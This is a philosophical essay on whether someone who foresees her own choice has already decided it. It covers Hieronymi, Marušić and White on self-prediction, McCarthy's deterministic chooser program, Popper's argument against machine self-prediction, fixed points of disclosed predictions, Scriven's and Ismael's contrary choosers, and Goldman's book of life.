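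Another of Hieronymi's examples counts against a possible defense of the target claim, that anyone who is certain what she will do has decided to do it. A woman who has trouble keeping up her morning walk pays neuroscientists to ensure that at 7:30 every day she will decide to go. One morning before 7:30, she sees the dreary weather and her warm coffee and decides to stay on the couch, though she is still confident that the scientists will change her mind. At 7:30 she thinks, "eh, fine, I'll go for a walk." If being certain that she would walk were enough for having decided to, then while she sat on the couch she would have decided both to stay in and to go out.

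Someone might doubt that a decision produced by a chip is really the walker's. It is also hard to call her undecided, since she has decided to stay in. Ruth is therefore the better example of an undecided person with foreknowledge. The walker's case shows that being certain of an act is different from having decided on it.

Levi could still answer that Ruth isn't absolutely certain. Therapists make mistakes, and while she is torn, it may be a serious possibility for her that she will refuse. That may well be true of most real people in her position. But then she falls short of absolute certainty because her source is fallible, not because the decision is her own. She would fall equally short if the therapist had told her what a neighbour was going to decide. And if she *knows* that she will adopt, she is a counterexample to Taylor even without absolute certainty.

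### The procrastinator

Professor Procrastinate has strong reasons to write a review on time, but he predicts that he won't, because he always puts things off. It is especially hard to say that he has already decided to delay, because he thinks he should write the review and might even make a side bet with a friend to force himself to finish it. People don't usually take such measures against their own decisions.

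If he thinks a bet might work, though, he is certain only that he will delay if he does nothing about it. Hieronymi considers a harder version, in which the person has found no way around the predicted bad decision and now faces the temptation he expected to give in to. She says he will still have to decide. If his prediction is right, he will decide badly, either by changing his mind about his reasons, at least for a while, or by acting against the reasons he still believes are better. She regards this as ordinary weakness of will and does not think its being predictable makes it any more puzzling.

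A prediction about a person's fate need not be about his decisions. An oracle tells Oedipus that he will kill his father. Hieronymi observes that Oedipus never wavers in his resolve not to do it, so the Fates have to deceive him. Even if he believed the oracle completely, he would not learn that he was going to decide to kill his father, because he never makes that decision.

Procrastinate's case is a problem for Levi's first step. If Procrastinate is fully certain that he won't write the review, then from his own point of view writing it isn't an option, so he has no choice to make and can't choose badly, which sounds much like an excuse. Levi can reply that Procrastinate shouldn't be certain, because he should treat every option as a serious possibility. Levi must then explain what is wrong with being certain when the evidence is as strong as Procrastinate's.

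### Whether one should use evidence about oneself

The philosopher Berislav Marušić has such an account. In an example he uses with the philosopher John Schwenkler, you are thinking of running a marathon whose organisers assign places by lottery. You have an 80 per cent chance of getting a place and, if you get one, an 80 per cent chance of running. Marušić and Schwenkler argue that you can't treat these chances alike, because you can decide to run on condition that you get a place, but not on condition that you run.

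They compare two things that might keep you at home on race day, a sprained ankle and a desire to sleep in. You can decide to run on the condition that your ankle is uninjured, because an injury would give you a reason not to run. Wanting to sleep in would give you no such reason, so your decision can't be conditional on your not wanting to. You should still consider how hard it is to follow through when deciding whether the race is worth the effort and how to train for it, but you shouldn't use that difficulty to predict whether you will run. Deciding to run the race differs from predicting whether a politician will enter an election, because your reasoning is supposed to make the answer true rather than match a fact that doesn't depend on it.

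White quotes Marušić's term "epistemic evasion" for the mistake of using evidence, rather than your reasons for and against doing something, to settle whether you will do it when it is up to you. Marušić says that a person who does this treats the matter as if it were not up to her, and so fails to take responsibility for it.

White replies with the case of someone who would like to call her mother on Mother's Day but expects to say something cruel once they are talking. She does treat her later conduct as something she can't settle now, because she suspects she would abandon any resolution to be kind. She can still hold that her own decisions will determine what she says, and that she will be responsible for them. White thinks she may be right to send an email instead.

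White does find one use of the prediction evasive. Pierre's friend has told him an embarrassing secret. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and expects to let this one out eventually, so he tells it now, when it will make him popular. Unlike Pierre, the woman who emails her mother has a reason that also supports the ideal course, calling and being kind, because she doesn't want to hurt her. Pierre's wish to be popular is a reason *against* the ideal course, keeping quiet, and loyalty to his friend had already outweighed it. White proposes that a person may use an expected failure to justify a second-best choice only if her reasons for that choice don't conflict with doing the best thing. He calls this an anti-opportunism constraint. Pierre could satisfy it if he told the secret now because he expected to let it out later, when it would do his friend much more harm.

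White isn't sure that this rule is enough. Patty, for example, is trying to give up smoking but keeps a nearly full packet of cigarettes because she will save about $10 if she relapses. Saving money is no reason against quitting, so the rule permits her to keep the packet. Yet something still seems wrong, because keeping it makes a relapse more likely.

Like the man who expected to gamble away his windfall, Pierre can be at fault and still know what he will do. Marušić's objection is about how people should form beliefs about their future. Even if asking her therapist is the wrong way for Ruth to settle whether she will adopt, the therapist may tell her anyway, and Ruth will then have good evidence for a true belief. Hieronymi agrees with Marušić that evidence of one's own weakness can show how difficult a plan is. She thinks one may also use it to predict what one will do, though she admits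 in a footnote that she may still owe an answer to his problem.

The marathon also separates deciding from knowing, but in the opposite direction to Ruth's case. Marušić and Schwenkler say that you may rationally decide to run and still not know that you will, because the one-in-five chance of failure defeats your knowledge. They compare this with doing a long calculation correctly and then learning that you often make mistakes, so that you no longer know the answer even though you got it right. But evidence from other people can also give you the answer to a sum you haven't finished. Marušić and Schwenkler would reply that calculating a sum doesn't make its answer true, whereas deciding to run is supposed to make it true that you will. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that nobody can tell you whether you will run before you have decided.

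### A program that lists its options

The computer scientist John McCarthy described a kind of chooser that makes it possible to test Levi's first step directly. McCarthy (2005), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, divides a deterministic decision into two stages. The program first works out which actions it could take and what would result from each. It then picks the action whose result it prefers, and does it. For two actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ in a situation $s$, the rule is

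$$\text{Choose}(a_1, a_2, s) = \begin{cases} a_1 & \text{if the program prefers } \text{Result}(a_1, s) \text{ to } \text{Result}(a_2, s) \\ a_2 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

McCarthy's example is "greedy John", who always prefers to be richer. Action $A_1$ would leave him with \$2 million and $A_2$ with \$1 million. These statements about results don't by themselves determine which action John will take, but together with the rule for choosing, they imply that he will take $A_1$. It is still true that $A_2$ *would* leave him with \$1 million, and John needs that fact to compare the two actions.

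Suppose a programmer adds the statement "John will take $A_1$" to John's memory, marked as certain. By Levi's first step, $A_2$ is no longer open to him. But his rule for choosing doesn't use this statement. John still works out both results, compares them, and picks $A_1$ because \$2 million is more. $A_2$ is still on his list, so the rule has something to exclude. White makes a similar point about people. If you are wondering whether to get up, the fact that you will probably stay in bed is no reason to stay there or to get up.

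John even satisfies Levi's further requirement that, for something to be an option, the agent must be certain she would carry it out if she chose it. McCarthy's program needs to know what would follow if it chose each action, which doesn't require thinking it might choose any of them.

Levi could object that John is too simple. A richer program might draw conclusions from everything in its memory, and get into trouble when it reasoned about an action that it was certain not to take. Whether that happens depends on how it reasons. In *Decision and Foreknowledge* (2021), J. Dmitri Gallow describes a choice between two boxes that always contain the same amount. A very reliable predictor has put \$100 in each box if it expected you to take the left one, and \$10 in each if it expected you to take the right one. Suppose you are certain that you will take the left box, and therefore that both contain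 \$100. If you took the right box instead, you would still get \$100, because taking it wouldn't change what is inside.

You might instead ask how likely you are to get \$100 *given* that you take the right box. You usually calculate this by dividing the probability that you take the right box and get \$100 by the probability that you take the right box. If you are certain that you won't take it, both probabilities are zero and the result is undefined. So certainty can prevent an agent from evaluating an option in one way but not in another. Some programs that reason about their own actions by searching for proofs do go wrong when they prove what they will do, but McCarthy's program doesn't evaluate its options that way.

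Nadia's chocolate ice cream still looks like a counterexample, because she would eat it if she chose to and yet doesn't regard it as open. McCarthy notes that people often drop actions with obviously bad consequences before they compare the rest. If reminded of one of these actions, they may say that they could do it but "really can't", and give a reason. This fits Nadia, who has already considered chocolate and rejected it because of the rash and the taste. Suppose instead that she likes chocolate and isn't allergic to it, and that her brother, who is always right about these things, has told her she will choose pistachio. She is just as certain that she won't have chocolate, but she has no reason yet to reject it and can still compare it with pistachio. In Kapitan's version, chocolate was no longer an option for her because she had already evaluated it.

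Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Ultimate Source* helps explain why certainty still *feels* like having no choice. He says the feeling of freedom comes from not knowing which decision you will make, combined with having options that your planning marks as within reach. According to him, the feeling can be missing when a decision is so strongly forced that you never notice any uncertainty. McCarthy's program needs only the options within reach, not the uncertainty. A person who is certain of her choice may lose the feeling of choosing even though she still compares her options and picks one.

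McCarthy's account also gives a way to tell whether a program that holds a prediction is still choosing. A program that plays noughts and crosses can compare the consequences of its possible moves, or it can look up each position in a prepared table of moves. Both programs may play the same moves, but McCarthy says that only the first has free will in his sense, because this depends on a program's structure as well as its behaviour. The same test applies to greedy John. Suppose the programmer leaves "John will take $A_1$" in his memory and swaps the two payments. If John still takes $A_1$, he is acting on the stored statement. If he is comparing results, he will take $A_2$, and the prediction will be false.

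## Popper's argument that a machine cannot predict itself

Greedy John got the prediction about his choice from a programmer, whereas Karl Popper considered machines that try to predict themselves. He argued that no machine can completely predict its own future, even in a world that follows Newton's laws and contains no quantum chance. He gave a talk on the subject in November 1948 and, according to the Online Archive of California, later expanded it into his article *Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics* (1950).

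Popper wanted to refute what he called "scientific" determinism, which adds to ordinary determinism the claim that science could in principle predict any event as precisely as anyone likes. Horgan, in *The Popper Paradox*, reports Popper's example of this view, that with enough physics and chemistry "you can predict what Mozart will write tomorrow". *Popper on Determinism* (1995) explains that Popper thought his defence of human freedom, creativity and rationality depended on defeating determinism.

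The best-known external predictor is the intelligence that Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined, which knows the position and motion of everything in the universe and calculates the whole future. But if the claim is that *science* could predict everything, the predictor must be able to exist in the world and do science there. Popper therefore replaced Laplace's intelligence with a calculating machine. Takács quotes Popper's conditions in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*: the machine is given all the physical laws, can do all the relevant mathematics and logic, is physical, and is part of the system it has to predict. It is an embedded predictor with as much computing power as one likes.

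Popper also required the predictor to know how precise its data must be. *The Open Universe*, a London Review of Books review of Popper's later book, explains that nobody can measure the present with absolute precision, so a "scientific" determinist must be able to say how precisely we have to measure it to predict the future with a given accuracy.

The machine is part of the world, so it has to predict its own future states too. The 1950 article gives three reasons why it can't predict them all. The machine cannot fully describe its own process of describing, it cannot have up-to-date information about itself, and it cannot predict whether it will be able to answer a certain question about its own consistency.

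### Describing the describing

Popper argued that a machine can never write a complete description of its own present state. Suppose Ada is a program trying to predict what she will do at noon, and she starts by writing such a description. Writing it changes her memory, so a complete description would also have to cover the writing. If she adds a note about the writing, that note also changes her memory and needs its own note.

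*Physical unknowables* uses Tristram Shandy, the narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel, to illustrate the problem. Shandy takes a year to write about the first day of his life. Each day he spends writing adds another day to the story, so he falls further behind.

It is tempting to conclude that nothing can contain a complete description of itself, because the description would have to contain another description, and so on for ever. But this is false. Consider the following instruction:

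> Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction will write out all of it, including the part in quotation marks. This avoids the endless series because the same words are used twice, once as an instruction and once as the text to copy.

A program can use the same trick. This one, in the programming language Python, prints its own code exactly:

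```python
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a piece of text under the name `s`. The second line prints that text after inserting a copy of it, in quotation marks, at the place marked `%r`. (In the stored text, `\n` stands for a new line and `%%` for a single percent sign.)

The mathematician Stephen Kleene proved a much more general result, the recursion theorem. Number all possible programs, and write $\varphi_i(x)$ for the output of program $i$ on the input $x$. Let $p(n,x)$ be any task that a computer can perform on the code $n$ of a program and an input $x$. Then there is a program $n_0$ that performs this task on *its own* code:

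$$\varphi_{n_0}(x) = p(n_0, x)$$

*Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation* (2016) applies the theorem to the simplest task, outputting the program's own code unchanged, and obtains a program that outputs a complete description of itself whatever its input. The theorem also allows a program to use its code in other ways, such as counting its lines or running a simulated copy of it for a thousand steps.

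The proof works much like the instruction about quotation marks. There is a mechanical way to take a program with two inputs and fix the first of them. Write $r(i,a)$ for the code of program $i$ with its first input fixed as $a$, so that $\varphi_{r(i,a)}(x) = \varphi_i(a,x)$. Let $q$ be a program that takes two inputs $a$ and $x$ and computes $p(r(a,a),x)$. Now fix the first input of $q$ as $q$ itself, and call the resulting program $n_0 = r(q,q)$. Then

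$$\varphi_{n_0}(x) = \varphi_q(q,x) = p(r(q,q),x) = p(n_0,x).$$

So Ada can have her complete code, and self-reference doesn't prevent her from reasoning about it. Gödel's theorem doesn't rule this out, though people sometimes claim it does. *The Design and Analysis of Virtual Network Configuration*, for instance, summarises the theorem as the claim that no formal system can describe itself with complete fidelity. That is wrong if a description is a complete text of the rules, as self-printing programs illustrate. Gödel's own remark, which *Physical unknowables* quotes from a letter, is narrower and compatible with such programs. He wrote that a language can't give a complete account of itself because it can't define truth for its own sentences.

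### Information that comes too late

Ada's code stays the same while she runs, but the contents of her memory change. To know her present state, she has to know her code, which step of the program she has reached, and what she has stored so far.

If Ada needs one second to list the contents of her memory, the list she finishes at one second past eleven describes her memory as it was at eleven or earlier. She could use her code to work out what has changed since then, but that also takes time and changes her memory again.

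Suppose instead that she knows the state she started in and simulates herself from the beginning. If each simulated step takes ten real steps, after a thousand real steps she has reached step 100 of the simulation, and after a million she has reached step 100,000 and is 900,000 steps behind. A machine that computes its own state by simulating its own steps therefore gets a description of a past state. The recursion theorem does not refute this part of Popper's argument.

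The delay wouldn't matter if Ada stopped changing. She could finish a description and shut down every other process, and the description would stay accurate as long as she did nothing. *Free will and the paradox of predictability* (Syrakos, 2024) makes the same exception for an idle machine. But Ada can't use the description for further calculation without changing the state it describes.

Suppose Oscar collects the data for Ada by reading her entire memory and instantly sending her the result. Ada still has to store the result, and her memory then contains something that Oscar's record left out. This is Popper's argument that a machine cannot have complete and up-to-date information about itself.

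Oscar could try to allow for this by sending a record that will be correct *after* Ada stores it. Whether he can depends on how much room the record takes up. A 1,000-bit memory cannot hold a list of all 1,000 of its bits and still have space for anything else. An abbreviated record might fit if the memory has a simple pattern, such as long rows of zeros, but most possible memories have no such pattern. A 1,000-bit memory has $2^{1000}$ possible states, and there are only $2^{990}-1$ records shorter than 990 bits, so records that short can describe fewer than one state in a thousand.

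Syrakos makes the limit stricter than it should be. He argues that a machine needs one bit of its present memory to predict each bit of its future memory, which would leave no room for anything else. But suppose Ada's code will make her erase her whole memory at noon. At eleven she can store the note "At noon every bit will be zero", which completely and correctly predicts her memory at noon. The note takes up very little space, so she has room to do other work until then.

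Syrakos also argues that predicting even one future state would require a machine to predict infinitely many. A machine that predicts itself at twice the speed of real time would, after 30 seconds, have worked out its state at 60 seconds. But that state must contain a prediction of its state at 120 seconds, which must contain a prediction for 240 seconds, and so on. Syrakos concludes that the machine would have to fit an infinite amount of information into a finite memory.

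This applies only to a machine that keeps predicting itself at that rate. Ada's note about noon contains no further predictions, because by noon she has erased it. Some endless futures also have finite descriptions. For example, "add one every second" describes all the later states of a simple counter. A machine without such a short cut would have to do an endless series of calculations in 30 seconds.

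New information about oneself needn't change what one does. Takács describes a man, Peter, whose computer predicts his decision from the laws of nature and the state of his brain. Reading the prediction changes his brain, so the data behind the calculation are out of date. Takács infers that Peter can't predict his own decision. But it follows at most that the prediction may have become false, because Peter may still press green after reading that he will.

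### A question about consistency

Popper's other argument of 1950 uses the work of the logician Kurt Gödel. Gödel studied systems of axioms and rules that can express basic arithmetic and whose axioms a machine could list. He showed that if such a system is consistent, meaning that it never produces a contradiction, then there are arithmetical statements it can neither prove nor disprove. He did this by constructing a statement that is true exactly when the system cannot prove it. He also showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

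Popper treats everything the machine will have in its memory at noon as such a system. He suggests that if somebody is going to ask the machine at noon whether this information is consistent, the machine cannot predict at eleven whether it will be able to answer. The question about consistency is undecidable for the machine, and he thinks the question about its future behaviour must then be undecidable too. If so, the machine's answer is a physical event that the machine can't predict.

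The philosophers Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers, whose work on predictability Takács discusses, reply that we can build a better machine. It is designed to predict physical events, so it can respond to every purely mathematical question with an error message. At eleven it can then predict that it will print the error message at noon, even though the question itself remains undecidable.

Popper required the predictor to be able to do all the relevant mathematics, so he might object that this machine is too weak. But it only leaves out judgments about its own consistency. To predict a physical event, it needs the laws, the data and the calculations that connect them, and it can use all of these without proving that it will never contradict itself.

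The argument is stronger if the machine searches for a proof of its own consistency with no time limit. If the machine is consistent, it will never find one, but it can't prove that it won't. An inconsistent system of the usual kind can prove anything, including its own consistency. So if the machine could prove that its search will never succeed, it could also prove that it is consistent, which Gödel showed a consistent system of this kind can't do.

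This limits what a machine can know about its own future, but the limit depends on a search with no deadline. A long enough calculation can determine whether the machine will find a proof *by noon*, because the machine can take only a finite number of steps before then. Ada has to press a button at noon, so her case also has a deadline. She may not have time to finish the calculation, but Gödel's theorem doesn't rule out an answer.

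### Predicting what one will discover

Popper returned to the subject in *The Open Universe*. He wrote the material in the 1950s as part of a long postscript to his main work on the philosophy of science, but it came out only in 1982–83 (Székely 2016, *Indeterminizmus, kvantummechanika és akaratszabadság Karl Popper „nyitott világegyetem”-ében*).

Sections 20 and 21 of the book are about the growth of knowledge. Discoveries affect what happens later, so anyone who wants to predict the whole future has to predict them. But a physicist who could write out tomorrow's new theory today, with all the reasons for accepting it, would have discovered it today rather than tomorrow. *Karl R. Popper's Refutation of Scientific Determinism* (1999) reports Popper's conclusion that nobody can completely predict the growth of knowledge from within the world.

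The word "completely" is important because people can predict their own results without having made the discovery. Suppose a mathematician is working on a conjecture, and a colleague with an excellent record tells her that she will prove it tomorrow. If she has good reason to trust him, she can know what she will prove before she has a proof.

Predicting a theory in full requires having the theory, but predicting that Ada will choose green requires only thinking of green, which she has been considering all along. Similarly, Ruth could foresee that she would adopt a child before she saw why she should. Popper's argument about discoveries therefore gives no reason to think that a person who foresees her decision has already made it.

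Section 22 applies the idea to machines that try to predict the results of their own calculations. If two identical machines start the same calculation at the same moment, and one tries to predict the other's result by going through the same steps, it will finish no earlier than the other. A machine that tries to predict itself this way has the same problem, and it also has its ordinary work to do. Popper concludes that no machine can predict the results of its own calculations before it has carried them out.

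This assumes that the machine has no quicker way to get the result. Suppose a program is about to add the whole numbers from one to a million, one at a time. It also has the formula $n(n+1)/2$, which gives 500,000,500,000 at once. The program can use the formula to correctly predict what it will print before it starts adding.

Even so, no machine can answer every question about its own future answers. Suppose we ask it, "Will your answer to this question be 'no'?" If it answers "yes", it has predicted that it will answer "no", and is wrong. If it answers "no", it has denied that it will answer "no", and is wrong again. A faster processor or a larger memory would not help. But this result requires a specially constructed question. "Will you press green at noon?" doesn't produce it unless the machine's choice depends on its answer in a way that makes either answer wrong.

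### A society of machines

Suppose Popper is right that every machine fails to predict some of its own future. Another machine might still predict the part that it misses. The following two claims are therefore different:

$$\exists P\, \forall E\; (P \text{ can predict } E) \qquad\qquad \forall E\, \exists P\; (P \text{ can predict } E)$$

If no machine can predict itself, then no single machine can predict every event. It could still be true that for every event there is some machine that can predict it. A passage that Takács quotes from Popper's 1950 article defines predictability in this second sense: "For every physical event there exists a predictor".

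Popper's answer is to treat a society of machines as a single machine. Suppose Ada asks Oscar, who is now also a program, to predict her, and he sends her his predictions. What Ada does next may depend on what Oscar sends, so predicting her completely requires predicting him too. Together they form one larger machine, which, like Ada, cannot completely predict itself. Adding a third machine to predict the two would only make the society larger. According to Takács, Popper already had a similar thought in 1950, that once a system obtains information about its predictor, its behaviour depends on the predictor's and the two become one system.

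*On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I* contains a later result of this kind, that even a finite world without quantum effects or chaos cannot have two infallible scientists. To illustrate, suppose we ask Ada whether Oscar's next answer will be "yes", and ask Oscar whether Ada's next answer will be "no". Ada is right only if they give the same answer, and Oscar is right only if their answers differ, so at least one of them must be wrong.

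This doesn't affect Oscar if he seals his prediction in an envelope. His forecast has no influence on Ada before noon, so he doesn't need to predict himself to predict her. The two of them cannot foresee everything about themselves as a pair, but he can still foresee which button she will press. Popper's extension of his argument from one machine to many works when the machines keep exchanging results, or when someone has to predict their whole society. It doesn't show that there is a particular event that every machine must fail to predict.

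Popper's argument also does not show that the world is undetermined. Takács reads Popper as concluding that it is, and argues that we should understand determinism as complete predictability, partly because physicists contrast quantum mechanics with full predictability. But Takács also describes "scientific" determinism as a much stronger doctrine than determinism itself, so refuting the stronger doctrine does not refute the weaker one.

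*The transcendental character of determinism* illustrates the difference between determinism and predictability with three bodies that attract one another, such as the sun, the earth and the moon. Newton's laws can determine how they move even though no simple general formula gives their future positions. The *London Review of Books* attributes a more modest aim to Popper than Takács does. On its account, Popper wanted to show that determinism doesn't follow from science, and he accepted that someone could reject Laplace's argument and still believe that every event has a cause.

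### What this leaves for red and green

Popper's surviving argument is about complete self-prediction. No machine that calculates without short cuts can keep an up-to-date account of everything it is doing as it runs, and no machine can correctly answer every question about its own answers. Both limits apply to Ada, however good her hardware is.

But Ada's choice between two buttons is only one bit of information. To predict it, she doesn't need to know what every part of her memory will contain at noon. Takács claims that a machine that predicts a chess program's moves must contain a full description of the program. The machine would need that description to be sure of predicting every move in every position. But when the program has only one legal move, anybody who knows the rules can predict that move.

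Suppose Ada's code will have her go through a long list of benefits and drawbacks for each button at ten to twelve, and choose the button with the higher total. At eleven she inspects her code and the list. She notices that every benefit of green is larger than the matching benefit of red, and that the drawbacks are the same. Without adding anything up, she can prove that green will have the higher total. She stores this result in a file that the choosing routine never reads, and at ten to twelve the routine calculates the totals and selects green.

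Ada has correctly predicted her choice, although she couldn't have listed every intermediate state of her memory. The recursion theorem explains how she can have her own code, and because her proof is shorter than her calculation, she can finish it first without simulating herself step by step. Ginet's defenders could still say that she decided at eleven, when she found the proof. That objection depends on what counts as deciding, and Popper's limits on machines don't support it.

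Engineers also try to build systems that partly predict themselves. *The Design and Analysis of Virtual Network Configuration* describes a communications network that uses itself to predict its future state. Its design allows for some error and assumes that the predictions will become more accurate as the predicted moment approaches. Such a system can be useful without predicting everything about itself because its users care about only a few of its future states, just as Ada needs to predict only one of hers.

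## Predictions that are told to the person they are about

Ada can store a correct forecast of her choice in a file that her choosing routine never reads. If the routine reads the file, the forecast becomes one of the causes of her choice and may turn out false as a result. The same can happen if she sees Oscar's card before noon.

A prediction is disclosed if it reaches the person it is about before she acts, even if nobody says it aloud. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, describes an insurance agent who looks at a driver's record and immediately turns down his application. The driver realises that the agent expects him to have another accident, which may lead him to drive more carefully and prove the agent wrong.

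### Response functions

Suppose Oscar tells Ada at half past eleven which button he expects her to press. For each prediction he might announce, there is something she would then do. The rule that connects the two is her response function, $f$. If he announces $P$, she does $f(P)$, so his announcement is true exactly when

$$P = f(P).$$

A prediction that satisfies this equation is a fixed point. With two buttons there are two possible announcements and two possible responses to each, which makes four response functions:

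| Response function | What Ada presses if she hears "red" | What she presses if she hears "green" | True announcements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always red | Red | Red | "Red" |
| Always green | Green | Green | "Green" |
| Conform | Red | Green | Either one |
| Contrary | Green | Red | None |

If Ada always presses green, Oscar can tell her so and be right. If she always does what he predicts, he will be right whatever he says. If she always does the opposite, there is no fixed point, meaning no prediction that stays true once he tells her. Better information about her wouldn't help Oscar, because he can announce only two things and she will make either one false.

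With $n$ options, there are $n$ possible responses to each of $n$ announcements, so there are $n^n$ response functions. A function has no fixed point if the chooser always picks an option other than the one announced. That leaves $n-1$ possible responses to each announcement, so $(n-1)^n$ functions have no fixed point. Their share is 8 out of 27, or about 30 per cent, for three options and about 35 per cent for ten. It rises towards $1/e$, about 37 per cent, but never reaches it. So most response functions allow at least one true announcement, however many options there are.

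### A box that does the opposite

A machine without a mind can be a contrary chooser. In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael (2019) imagines a box with a red light and a green light. If someone enters the prediction that it will flash green, it flashes red, and if they enter red, it flashes green. Anyone who can write a simple program could make one, and it would work even in a deterministic world.

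Ismael then asks what happens if we connect the box to a machine that has full information about the past and the laws of nature. Determinism seems to guarantee that the machine can predict which light will flash. But the machine has to enter its prediction into the box, and the box will then flash the other light.

When we run this experiment, the machine enters "green", say, and the box flashes red. This leads to a contradiction only if we also assume that the machine's prediction is correct. Ismael compares this to a time travel story by the philosopher John Earman, in which a rocket fires a probe into the past unless a safety switch is on, and the switch comes on if a sensor detects the probe arriving. The rocket therefore fires if and only if it doesn't fire. This is impossible, so something in the description must be wrong.

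According to Ismael, determinism does not guarantee that a machine could have enough information to predict what happens next. The *whole* state of the world determines what happens next, so an incomplete list of facts is not enough. In Newton's physics, one could always add another object whose pull would change the result. The problem is easier to see in relativity, where nothing travels faster than light. Light takes roughly forty minutes to reach us from Jupiter, so a flash that leaves Jupiter at 10:50 could affect Ada before noon, but Oscar cannot detect it at eleven.

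This explains why a deterministic world need not contain a perfect predictor. But Oscar would fail against a contrary chooser even if someone gave him all the missing facts, because he would still have to announce either "red" or "green", and the chooser would then do the opposite. Ismael traces this second problem to the prediction's effect on the event. To predict the box, the machine needs information about what will go into it, which is the same prediction it has yet to make.

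### Working out a prediction that nobody announces

Oscar could avoid the problem by keeping his prediction secret. Scriven argued that even this might not be enough, because Ada could work out the prediction for herself. Let $I$ be the information Oscar uses. The argument goes:

1. Ada wants to make Oscar's prediction false more than she wants either button.
2. She knows what $I$ contains, and she has time to work out everything it implies about her choice.
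3. Suppose $I$ is true and implies that she will press green. Oscar is rational, so he predicts green.
4. Ada works this out too, and presses red.
5. So if $I$ is true, it cannot imply that she will press green. By the same reasoning, it cannot imply that she will press red.

Scriven concluded that even the fullest possible knowledge of such a person would give no one grounds to predict her choice. He argued that even God could know what we will do only by keeping that knowledge from us or by taking away our capacity to be contrary.

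Scriven uses an experiment on himself to answer the objection that a person about whom Oscar knew everything would *have to* do what Oscar predicted. Someone guesses whether Scriven will turn his head left or right and announces the guess, and Scriven turns it the other way. Each guess has one chance in two of matching what an all-knowing psychologist would have announced. After ten rounds, Scriven has defied every guess, and the chance that none of them matched is only 1 in 1,024. This is good evidence that people can defy predictions they hear. But the experimenter tells Scriven each prediction, so the experiment is no evidence for step 2, which requires Ada to find out a prediction that nobody has told her.

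Lewis and Richardson attack that step in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966). To predict Ada, Oscar has to work out the result of her calculations, and she has to work out the result of his. The more one of them calculates, the more the other has to. Scriven's argument requires that both can finish, and Lewis and Richardson see no reason to think this is possible.

To see how it could fail, suppose Oscar and Ada each need at least one more step than the other to finish, so they can't both finish. If Oscar can do a million and one steps and Ada can do a million, he finishes and she doesn't. She never learns his prediction, so she can't defy it. If we give her two more steps, she can finish but he can't, so he can only guess and has no prediction for her to defy.

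Lewis and Richardson accept that for any predictor there could be a chooser it fails to predict, but they deny that there could be one chooser whom *every* possible predictor fails to predict. Letting Ada, the chooser, take as long as she needs to finish calculating before she chooses doesn't help. If she could have unlimited time, so could Oscar, the predictor, and they would go on calculating forever unless both can finish after all.

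In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (2010), Rummens and Cuypers note that some works, including the statistician I. J. Good's *Free Will and Speed of Computation* (1971), treat the puzzle as a question of who calculates faster. They answer that the predictor must commit to a prediction at a definite time before the act. Otherwise, a fast enough Oscar could win by waiting until Ada had no time to react, which would hardly count as predicting her.

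If Oscar announces his prediction at half past eleven, Ada doesn't have to reproduce his calculation, so speed no longer matters. She only has to press the other button. The objection about calculation is therefore serious for Scriven's version, but it doesn't affect the version in which the chooser is told the prediction.

### Forecasts from outside and inside the world

Rummens and Cuypers explain the difference between an external and an embedded predictor with equations. Let $U_0$ be the state of the world at the start, $P$ the prediction Oscar announces, and $A$ what Ada does. In a deterministic world, the starting state fixes both, through laws that we can write as two functions, $g$ and $h$. An external predictor makes a further prediction, $P^*$, which is not an event in the world. For her prediction to be correct, three equations must hold:

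$$P = g(U_0), \qquad A = h(U_0), \qquad P^* = A.$$

There are three unknowns, $P$, $A$ and $P^*$. The external predictor can use the second equation to find $A$ and then set $P^*$ equal to it. For Oscar to be correct, a different set must hold:

$$P = g(U_0), \qquad A = h(U_0), \qquad P = A.$$

These three equations have two unknowns. The first two determine $P$ and $A$, so the third may fail. It holds if both are green, but fails if Oscar says "red" and Ada presses green.

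Suppose Ada is contrary, and Oscar follows a rule of writing "red" whenever he can't find a prediction that would come true. He writes "red", and Ada presses green. An external predictor can work out both events in advance. Oscar can too, if he knows his own rule and knows that Ada is contrary. But he can't correctly *announce* that she will press green, because she would then press red.

Rummens and Cuypers use this to find the mistake in Scriven's argument. In this example the full information does imply that Ada will press green. The mistake is the assumption in step 3 that Oscar will then predict green, because making that prediction is a physical event that would change what she does. A conclusion can follow from true information even if nobody in the situation could announce it without making it false.

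They also claim, more generally, that a person who conforms to a disclosed prediction is an exceptional case, and that the equation $P = f(P)$ will generally have no solution. The count of response functions does not support this. With two options, three of the four functions have a solution, and with any larger number of options, more than 63 per cent do. A response function has one solution on average, because each of the $n$ possible announcements comes true under one in every $n$ functions.

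Counting functions does not tell us how common each kind is in real life. But many everyday choices would be the same whatever anyone predicted, and these have a fixed point too. Rummens and Cuypers admit that they have no general theory of when their equations are unsolvable. They are right that nothing guarantees that Oscar's announcement will match Ada's act. Even if she always presses green, he might announce red. That would mean he had failed to find the true announcement, not that there wasn't one.

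### The book of life

Alvin Goldman's *Actions, predictions, and books of life* (1968) considers a book that correctly predicts a person's whole life. Goldman suggests that in some possible deterministic worlds the person could read the book without making any of it false.

Whether a prediction can stay correct after the person it is about reads it depends on that person. Broadview Press' *Free Will* (2011) describes Fred Schmidlap, a perverse man for whom there can't be a correct "book of life", a written account of everything he will do. A psychologist could still correctly predict the colour of his socks, as long as Fred didn't find out about the prediction. Other people could read their own books and the books could still be correct, as long as reading about an action didn't cause them to do something else.

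Rummens and Cuypers accept that such a book is possible but call it a quirky exception, because every prediction in it must remain true after the person reads it. Their case is stronger here than for single predictions. Suppose a book describes ten choices between two options, each choice depends only on what the book says about it, and the four response functions are equally common. The chance that all ten choices have a fixed point is $(3/4)^{10}$, or about 6 per cent. For a hundred choices, it is less than one in a trillion. But foreknowledge of a decision requires only one true prediction, so the difficulty of writing a whole book does not rule out foreknowledge.

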